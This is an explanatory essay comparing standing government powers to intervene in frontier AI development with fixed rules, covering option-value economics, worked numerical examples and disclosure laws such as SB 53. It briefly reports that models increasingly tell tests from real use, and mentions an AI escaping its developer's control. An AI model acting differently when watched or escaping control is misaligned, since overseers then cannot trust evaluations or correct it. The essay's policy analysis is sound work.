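# Institutional options for intervening in AI development, compared with fixed rules

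## The problem of regulating AI too early or too late

An institutional option is a public authority's standing ability to intervene later in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), if it chooses to. It can be a team that tests models, a legal right to see what a company knows, or a power to delay a product. The more familiar approach is a fixed rule, which tells developers now what they must do. Options appeal to people who think that lawmakers know too little today to write good rules, and that by the time they know enough it may be too late to start building institutions. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), makes the most explicit case for options.

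The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to regulate AI. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to those risks.

### How a frontier model comes about, and where an authority could step in

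A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and do many other things. Few organisations can build a frontier model, because developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known builders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

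Developers build AI systems in steps that overlap in practice. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, and can already filter out some dangerous knowledge at this stage. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Engineers combine the finished model with other software, such as filters for harmful content and tools that let it act on a computer. The company then deploys the system to its own staff, outside customers or both, and continues to monitor and update it.

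A critical point is a moment in this process when intervention can still change the outcome. The start of pre-training is the easiest to see from outside, because a run needs so much hardware for so long. A government that knew of a planned run could ask for a safety plan, or for better protection against theft, before the developer spent the money, but it could not judge the model, which would not exist yet. The start of training has also become less informative. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and new techniques have made some projects less dependent on large central facilities.

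Once post-training has produced a working model, tests of it would give an authority real evidence. That evidence would be imperfect, because pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system behaves in the world, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

A model's first internal use may matter more than its release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes such use as upstream of release because it shapes which public systems will exist and how soon. A law whose duties begin at release applies too late to affect those choices. A law that covers internal use is hard to apply because the line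 between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" blurs when the users are the company's own researchers. Regulators also cannot find out which internal systems exist without information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose.

That circle matters most when AI does much of the research that improves AI, a point with no fixed place in the sequence. Each generation of models would then speed up work on the next, leaving an authority less time to learn and respond. An early form of this already exists. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some leading companies have reported that current models write a significant majority of the code for their successors. Code is only one part of research, and it is harder for an outsider to see how much of the rest AI does. A government could try to measure it. In the newsletter *Import AI 456*, Clark summarises work by economists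 who suggest that the degree of automation in key research sectors could give early warning of a sharp acceleration in growth.

For some models, release is the last chance to intervene. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it after an incident. But developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards and run the models unmonitored. An authority may learn a great deal from an incident with such a model, but too late to do much about the model itself.

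### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor, gives an example in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Around 2006 Marchant took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later the United States still had no binding law specific to it. Marchant's answer is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court directly enforces. Such measures are quick to write and easy to revise. But Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, catalogued 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

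A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but would not solve the deeper one that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Controlling a technology requires both knowledge that it does or will do harm and the ability to change it, and Collingridge argued that societies rarely have the two at once. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution from millions of them or the problem of lead in petrol, so even a parliament able to legislate overnight would not have known what rules to write. By the time everyone could see the harm, a great many other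 things depended on the car as it was.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he looked for ways to make later change cheaper. He argued that decision-makers should prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct at little cost. Keeping options open was one of several ways to do this; Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also list managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

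The philosopher Marvin Croy thinks that this admission undoes much of the argument. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have said how much flexibility was worthwhile. As Croy (1996) observes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, every decision also closes some options and opens others, and what matters is whether the useful ones stay open. Knowing which are useful requires some prediction. The objection applies to AI as well. An agency that hires biologists to test for weapons knowledge is guessing where the danger lies, and those biologists may be of little help if the danger turns out to be an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Still, Croy concludes that partial prediction is often possible and is enough to justify some investment in flexibility.

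The historical record also suggests that the dilemma is real but less crippling than Collingridge made it sound. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, separates knowledge from control and asks how each has fared in practice. In civil aviation, for example, engineers cannot fully analyse in advance how such a complex system might fail, yet flying has become extraordinarily safe because competent organisations run it, designs are highly standardised and nobody seriously opposes strict safety. The article puts AI in a much more difficult group, with technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that legal boundaries tend to cover too much or too little, and small technical advances escape them. Frontier AI seems to have features of both groups. Its uses are just as diffuse, but only a handful of companies build it, which is a reason to look for control at the development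 stage.

The same article divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government can acquire competence, administrative capacity and legal authority years ahead, but political support is harder to secure in advance. When the government wants to act, it will face any companies, investors and users that have come to depend on the technology. Already having the legal power spares it only the fight over new legislation.

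### Fixed rules, discretion and options

A fixed rule is a requirement whose content and scope lawmakers settle in advance and can change only through new legislation or a similarly slow process. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete almost immediately. The comparison slightly overstates their case, since the cost of a final run excludes earlier experiments. Still, changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

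Discretion is an authority's freedom to decide case by case whether and how to act. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and largely lets a regulator, the European AI Office, define which models those are. But the AI Office cannot change the Act's fixed rule that the duties attach to models rather than to the companies that make them, even though it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

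An institutional option exists before anyone decides whether to use it, and it may go unused for years. Winter and Bullock suggest a small one, a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government would keep ready to call in during an emergency, though it might never do so.

Building a power to intervene and using it are separate decisions. A legislature builds the power when it pays for staff, grants legal authority and opens a channel for information. A regulator uses it when it looks at particular evidence and orders something. Someone can support a power to delay releases and oppose every delay proposed so far without contradiction. Building the power mostly costs public money, whereas using it can deprive a company of its product and the public of whatever good the product would have done. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes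 years, but an emergency might leave only days to decide whether to act. A government that waits to build the power until it is sure it wants to intervene will probably be too late.

The separation is incomplete because a power is easier to misuse once it exists. Clark notes that a motivated government can interpret an authority far more forcefully than its drafters intended.

### The argument of "Radical Optionality"

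Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. Their essay appeared in April 2026 and starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Profound uncertainty surrounds what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should handle them.
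3. A technology of that importance, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

The essay does not defend the claim about ten years. A later restatement by Bullock (2026) requires a weaker assumption, addressing anyone who sees even a small chance of such systems within about 15 years.

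Winter and Bullock conclude from these premises that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while "rapidly building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities" that they may need, in the words of *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay. They argue that safety does not always come at the expense of innovation, because some measures add safety with almost no burden on developers. These include duties to disclose information, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff in government. They also argue that Congress should not displace state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them.

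The word "radical" refers to the effort. A draft dated 20 April called for "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital; the published text, which Clark quotes, has "an extraordinary amount". The reasoning behind both versions is that if the stakes match those of the Industrial Revolution and the only real cost is public money, a measure is worth paying for even when it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. This holds only if the measure is very unlikely to do harm, which explains why the paper insists so firmly on light burdens. Clark, who works at Anthropic, agrees with all the recommendations, which is at least some evidence that developers do not expect the burdens to be heavy.

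Winter and Bullock compare their strategy with three others, one of which is permissionless innovation. Its supporters, such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, want government to enforce existing law, help industry agree on voluntary standards and otherwise stay out of the way. They can point to a poor record of early regulation. A commentary in Lawfare argues that premature rules do more damage than continued study, because legal mistakes are hard to correct and outdated rules end up governing new technology. A favourite example is nuclear power, which regulators arguably made so expensive that dirtier power stations kept running and many people died as a result. Winter and Bullock accept most of this, but reply that hardly anyone extends the principle to private ownership of nuclear weapons, and that transformative AI might have comparable military importance. Public oversight would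 then come whatever libertarians preferred, and an unprepared government would probably do it badly. This reply will not persuade readers who doubt that AI will ever become so powerful. Winter and Bullock recognise this, since they think techno-optimists who want no regulation are usually, at least tacitly, sceptical about AI's future capabilities.

Those who favour strong precaution argue that if a technology could end human life, even a small probability of that outcome outweighs any finite benefit. They would therefore require developers to prove a system safe before building it, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Winter and Bullock answer that regulation can itself do harm, that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies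 have usually done more good than harm. This seems the weakest step in the essay, because by their own first assumption transformative AI has at most a couple of precedents, and the historical record could not include a technology that wiped out humanity. They object less to the milder precaution of EU policy, which weighs the downsides of regulating against the downsides of not regulating. Judging by the summary of a podcast by Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, they worry that Europe may regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules.

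Anticipatory regulation is attractive because it could prevent harm, and its supporters believe that regulators can foresee enough to write sensible rules early. Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at this. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Their criticism applies to anyone who writes detailed rules based on a forecast. It largely doesn't apply to the writers on responsible innovation whom Genus and Stirling discuss, who define anticipation as exploring possibilities, "not making predictions". An agency that works through several possible futures and prepares for each comes close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, since they accept that some anticipation is unavoidable.

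Winter and Bullock judged that a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, whereas modest measures to build capacity could pass. They therefore argue that advocates of stricter rules should support those measures and keep campaigning for more. The two sides could work together for some time, until one of them believed it was time to use the new powers. Winter and Bullock concede that not everyone will agree on when that is.

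## When an option to intervene is worth more than a rule

An option to intervene is valuable because a government may learn something before it has to choose. Economists have studied this kind of value since the 1970s. Their work helps show when keeping a choice open is worthwhile and when a government would do better to write a rule today.

### Quasi-option value and real options

The original problem was how to treat a natural asset, such as land, when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. Arrow and Fisher (1974) addressed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Henry (1974) in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Someone who preserves a wild area this year can still build on it next year, but building is permanent. Preservation therefore has value beyond what the land provides in the meantime, because it lets the owner act on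 what they learn later. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain very valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who had to decide the forest's whole future today would clear it, because clearing it now is worth more than the average value of preserving it for good. An owner who can wait and see would keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. That is worth 232 on average, more than either immediate choice. Waiting is worth more only because the owner learns the forest's value before choosing.

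Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general two-period choice. Let P and D be the second-period benefits of preserving and of developing, both uncertain today, and let E stand for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The two choices are then worth:

- **Wait:** first-period benefit of preserving + E[max(P, D)]
- **Develop now:** first-period benefit of developing + E[D]

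A careless analyst would credit waiting with only max(E[P], E[D]), the benefit of whichever use looks better on average today. The quasi-option value is what the analyst leaves out:

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

It is never negative, and it falls to zero if the same use would be best whatever the owner learned.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 today and from next year will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now earns 600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen earns an average of 773 in today's money, so a company that builds at once gives up 173. Economists call the right to postpone an investment a real option, by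 analogy with the financial option to buy a share at a set price. Fisher shows that the two formulas are equivalent. In both, information and flexibility are valuable only together, because the decision-maker must learn something new and still be able to change course.

The theory implies delaying whichever step is hard to reverse, but people disagree about which step that is for AI. Winter and Bullock worry that regulation is harder to undo than one might expect, so they would hold off on rules. Someone who thinks the spread of a dangerous AI system is permanent can use the same formula to argue for holding off on AI. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a country can't recover either the money it spends on cutting emissions or the climate it had before. Quasi-option value therefore doesn't automatically favour institutional options over rules.

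An institutional option has value only if the authority learns something that would change its decision, learns it in time and is still able to act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites an older caution that a real option also needs a bounded downside. The analogy with finance is weakest here, because the buyer of a share option can lose only the price of the option. A government that relies on an option to intervene can lose what it spent on the option and also suffer all the harm it failed to prevent, so the option's value depends heavily on the authority's reliability.

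### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the comparison concrete. Suppose the next generation of AI is dangerous with probability p, and that a dangerous system causes harm of 100 if nobody intervenes. Intervening costs 8, mostly in lost or delayed benefits, and reduces the harm to 20. The government can do nothing, impose the intervention now as a fixed rule, or pay 1 for an authority that can intervene later. If the system is dangerous, the authority sees this and acts in time with probability q. If the system is safe, there is a 10 per cent chance that the authority raises a false alarm and intervenes anyway. The expected costs are:

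- **Doing nothing:** 100p
- **A rule now:** 8 + 20p
- **The option:** 1 + p × [28q + 100(1 − q)] + (1 − p) × 0.8

The 28 is the cost of a successful intervention plus the harm that remains, and the 0.8 is a 10 per cent chance of wasting 8. At p = 0.1 the cost of the option simplifies to 11.72 − 7.2q.

| Chance of danger (p) | Do nothing | Rule now | Option at q = 0.7 | q above which the option is cheapest |
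|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 8.40 | 2.78 | never |
| 0.10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 6.68 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 16.44 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 18.00 | 26.20 | 0.93 |

At a 10 per cent chance of danger, even a fairly unreliable authority is worth setting up, because the rule would usually impose a loss of 8 when there was no danger. At 30 per cent, the rule is better unless the authority is very reliable. With q at 0.7, the option is the best choice only when the chance of danger is between about 3.5 and 21.5 per cent. Options are most useful when a danger is serious enough to prepare for but still fairly unlikely. Someone who thinks disaster is as likely as not should usually prefer the rule.

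The example favors the rule by assuming that everyone obeys it and that it always works. If the rule works only nine times in ten, it costs 16.4 at p = 0.3, almost the same as the option. Enforcing a rule also takes inspectors and legal powers, so some of the capacity that Winter and Bullock want would be useful under either approach.

### Seeing, judging, deciding and acting

A q of 0.7 is hard to achieve, because the authority has to see the relevant facts, judge correctly that they mean danger, decide to intervene, and carry out the intervention before the harm occurs. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, then q is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If each succeeds only eight times in ten, q falls to about 0.41. To reach the 0.81 required for the option when p is 0.3, each step has to succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

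One unreliable step can make an option to intervene worse than doing nothing, even when the other three steps are reliable. Suppose an authority sees, judges and acts with 90 per cent reliability, but political constraints mean it can decide to intervene only 30 per cent of the time. Then q is about 0.22, and at p = 0.1 the expected loss with the option is 10.15, slightly more than with doing nothing. Making the other three steps perfect would reduce the loss to 9.56, while raising the weak step from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce it to 8.57. Some steps are much easier to fund than others. A government can hire excellent model testers, but their work would add little to q if nobody had the legal power to stop a release.

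Multiplying four separate track records can be too pessimistic, since an authority competent enough to notice a danger is probably also better than most at judging it. It may also be too optimistic, because the most alarming findings are likely to concern the most valuable models, where companies will fight hardest against intervention.

### The 95 per cent argument

Winter and Bullock think that even when a measure is 95 per cent likely to achieve nothing, the remaining 5 per cent chance justifies its cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

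A measure with a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even if success is worth 20 times what the measure costs, so success would have to be worth $20 billion for a $1 billion programme. If an AI catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a successful programme would only need to lower its probability by 0.02 percentage points. Anyone who accepts Winter and Bullock's assumptions about the stakes should think that many programmes meet this low threshold. To repay its cost a "thousand times over", the programme would need success to be worth $20 trillion, which means lowering the probability of the catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and it is hard to believe that a typical hiring reform would do that.

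The worked example also supports the basic claim. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the authority has only a 5 per cent chance of ever being useful, yet the option costs 8.12, compared with 10 for doing nothing. But this depends on the authority being mostly harmless in the other 95 per cent of cases. If it raised false alarms about 40 per cent of safe systems instead of 10 per cent, the option would cost 10.28, more than doing nothing. Winter and Bullock recognise the danger of "giving regulators hammers", but answer that testing, disclosure and better hiring do not lend themselves to abuse. This is a reasonable defence of those measures, but it gives much less support to a power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, and the authority may be unable to act without that power.

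The argument has two other limits. It compares capacity with doing nothing, so a cheap fixed rule with a 5 per cent chance of preventing the same harm would pass the same test. It also works better for money than for the other resources Winter and Bullock want to use. Political capital and people who can test frontier models are scarce. If lawmakers use up their attention on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of failure, they may never pass one with an 80 per cent chance of failure. A measure that uses scarce resources therefore needs to beat their best alternative use, not just break even.

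### Expiry, irreversible harm and delayed benefits

Some options to intervene can be lost before anyone uses them. Winter and Bullock give the example of a company that discovers a dangerous capability in a model before release. If the model's weights are secure, the company can delay the release until it has suitable safeguards. If a foreign power has already stolen the weights, delay achieves very little. Protecting weights from theft is therefore valuable even to a government that does not currently want to restrict anything.

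An option to intervene can also expire because AI advances faster than the authority can act. Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure taken from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Because better models accelerate the research on their successors, half the progress takes about 15 months and the other half takes only the last three. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. An authority that waited until AI was halfway would therefore have about three months to assess the situation, decide what to do and act.

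Better evidence can thus arrive just as intervention stops working. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders is most useful before anyone knows much about the disease. They argue that when a failure can spread through connected systems, the losses from delay tend to multiply, while those from acting early only add up. They therefore want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from people who test a model for dangerous abilities. The argument is persuasive for harms that spread quickly, such as an attack on linked infrastructure, but less so for gradual harms, which leave time to correct a mistake.

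Suppose that, in the worked example, some damage becomes permanent during the wait for proof, so a successful intervention leaves harm of 60 rather than 20. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.7, the cost of the option rises from 6.68 to 9.48, and the option loses nearly all its advantage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook on economic modelling, describes the same balance in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action.

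The benefits of AI favour the option over the rule. Suppose a restriction would delay useful medicines and other gains, so that intervening causes a loss of 20 instead of 8. At p = 0.1, the expected loss is then 22 under the rule and 8.6 under the option, because the authority would intervene in only about one case in six. If intervening causes a loss of only 2, however, the expected loss is 4 under the rule and 5.72 under the option. Precautions with a small burden are therefore better as rules, even when danger is unlikely. Winter and Bullock's programme is consistent with this, since a duty to publish a safety plan is a fixed rule with a small burden.

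### Economic models of regulating AI while learning about it

In the worked example, learning is a single event. Economists have built models in which society learns gradually, and these models differ mainly in where the knowledge comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In their numerical illustration, this probability starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula for updating beliefs, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8 per cent. If a disaster happens, half of the sectors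 using the new technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage in those sectors is between one and five times their output.

The best policy in this model is to let the technology spread slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The faster-growing technology spreads more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more productive technology is also more destructive, and because its distant benefits are so large that a short delay hardly matters. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with the output.

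Private companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax cannot correct the order of adoption, so Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors adopt freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving companies alone. A ban with an end date is much closer to a fixed rule than to an institutional option, so a model built around learning can still support a rule.

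Several assumptions limit what this result tells a government about frontier AI. It assumes that society is neutral towards risk and that foreign rivals play no part. The growth advantage of 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points is also tiny compared with the upheaval Winter and Bullock have in mind. Most importantly, the result assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, identified the same assumption, "independent learning", in Arrow and Fisher's original result.

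Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, drops that assumption. If regulators learn about harms only when people use AI in the real world, they learn nothing by delaying, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of this work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Gans is convincing about such harms, which a society can observe and partly repair. But for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, learning from use might mean learning from an attack, and testing before release looks like a much better way to learn.

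In practice people learn in both ways, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care more about the gains or less about the harms than society does. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator sets using what it has learned so far. If the company wants to rush, the cap holds it to the pace the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes slower than the cap, it is guarding against bad news, which society has at least as much reason to fear, so its caution helps everyone.

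The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace, so it works even for a government that cannot bind its successors. The policy combines a rule with an option, since a limit applies from the start and the regulator keeps the power to raise it or leave it unchanged. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that limiting the speed of development now makes it possible to halt development later. This challenges a strategy that builds capacity while leaving speed alone. They do not say where the limit should be or how anyone would enforce it.

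A regulator may also be unsure how much a delay would improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that must write its rules before knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without protection. Making it safe enough takes at least 17.2 months, even if all the company's computing power goes to safety research, and the two promises allow 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

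One plan does the safety research first and then repeats the normal course of development. By then the stock of chips is much larger, so development needs a smaller share of it. When safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and costs customers 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the cheapest plan of this kind would cost 4.1 per cent. The difference between the two costs gives a rough idea of how much good evidence could save. Timing also matters, because a pause cannot undo a breach of the ceiling that has already happened.

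Gan's paper on racing adds that the reach of an intervention matters as much as its timing. Three competing companies take 18 months to pass through the dangerous period, whereas a common limit on research would extend that to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Safety audits that leave each company free to choose its speed do not slow the race. An authority that can monitor every company but restrain only one would therefore have a much weaker option than its budget suggests.

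All of these models assume favorable conditions for the regulator. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate what an ideal planner would do, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that no company can exceed the speed limit, and Gan's risk ceiling requires outside assessors who can measure the chance of catastrophe. In the worked example, these assumptions would be close to setting q at 1. The results are therefore best read as an upper limit on what learning and adjusting could achieve, since a real authority would lose some of that value at each of the four steps.

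## How authorities learn what developers know

An authority cannot respond to a danger it does not know about, and most of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. Transparency requirements make companies publish information so that anyone can examine it. Under a reporting requirement, a company gives information to a government body, usually in confidence, so the information can be much more detailed. Winter and Bullock recommend using both, because companies cannot safely publish trade secrets, and a government office working alone would miss things that academics and campaigners might notice. They also want governments to start now, so that agencies have practice in handling company secrets before an emergency.

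### What companies must publish

In September 2025, California passed the first US law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom ordered after vetoing SB 1047. The state lets companies design their own safety measures, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose how they do so. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) call these requirements "evidence-generating transparency measures", which are similar to what Winter and Bullock want from regulation at this stage.

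The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, its risks and any role outside evaluators played in assessing those risks. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, the law defines a risk as catastrophic if it would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it sets no standard for how well a company must manage such risks. A company only has to explain whether and how it manages them, but it must then follow the framework it has published.

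This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break. Still, companies disclosed little before the law. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news outlet, reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford study regularly reported incidents, and that average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year.

Enforcement is the weaker half of "trust but verify". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objected that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That prediction seems to have been right. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an outside watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI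 of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published its commitments. But a watchdog can notice a missing document much more easily than a misleading one. Winter and Bullock therefore see audits as the next step, with independent or government auditors checking both whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

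### California, New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also require safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the AI Act.

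| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In use; the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |
| Main coverage | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same as SB 53 | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
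| Who receives reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Regular confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Modelled on SB 53 | The framework covers it, but the report on a model is due only when the model goes on the EU market |
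| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so the Code reaches smaller developers. It also requires companies to report more. A company must describe its safety measures in a framework and then explain in a separate report how each model complies with it, and some of this goes to the AI Office without becoming public. Winter and Bullock think it appropriate that the states require less, because state governments generally lack the staff and secure systems to use detailed secrets. Winter and Bullock would leave confidential reporting mostly to the federal government.

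Under SB 53's confidential reporting channel, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the law firm Sidley. This matters because a state might otherwise know nothing about a model until its release. But the summary is only as good as the company's own assessment, and an emergency office has little experience of reading such documents.

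The penalties differ far more than the duties. The law firm O'Melveny puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single model. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million. A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing might accept the Californian fine, although it would also have to consider the damage to its reputation.

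The Office of Emergency Services can share what it learns with other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to delay or withdraw a model. From 2027 the office will also publish anonymised summaries of incident reports, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. Until then, outsiders have no official count of these reports to help them judge how well the reporting system works.

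### The federal reporting rule that never took effect

The United States nearly adopted a national reporting requirement. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Bureau would then have sent them written questions about their internal safety test results and how they protected model weights from theft, and they would have had 30 days to reply. Officials would therefore have learned of some training runs before they began.

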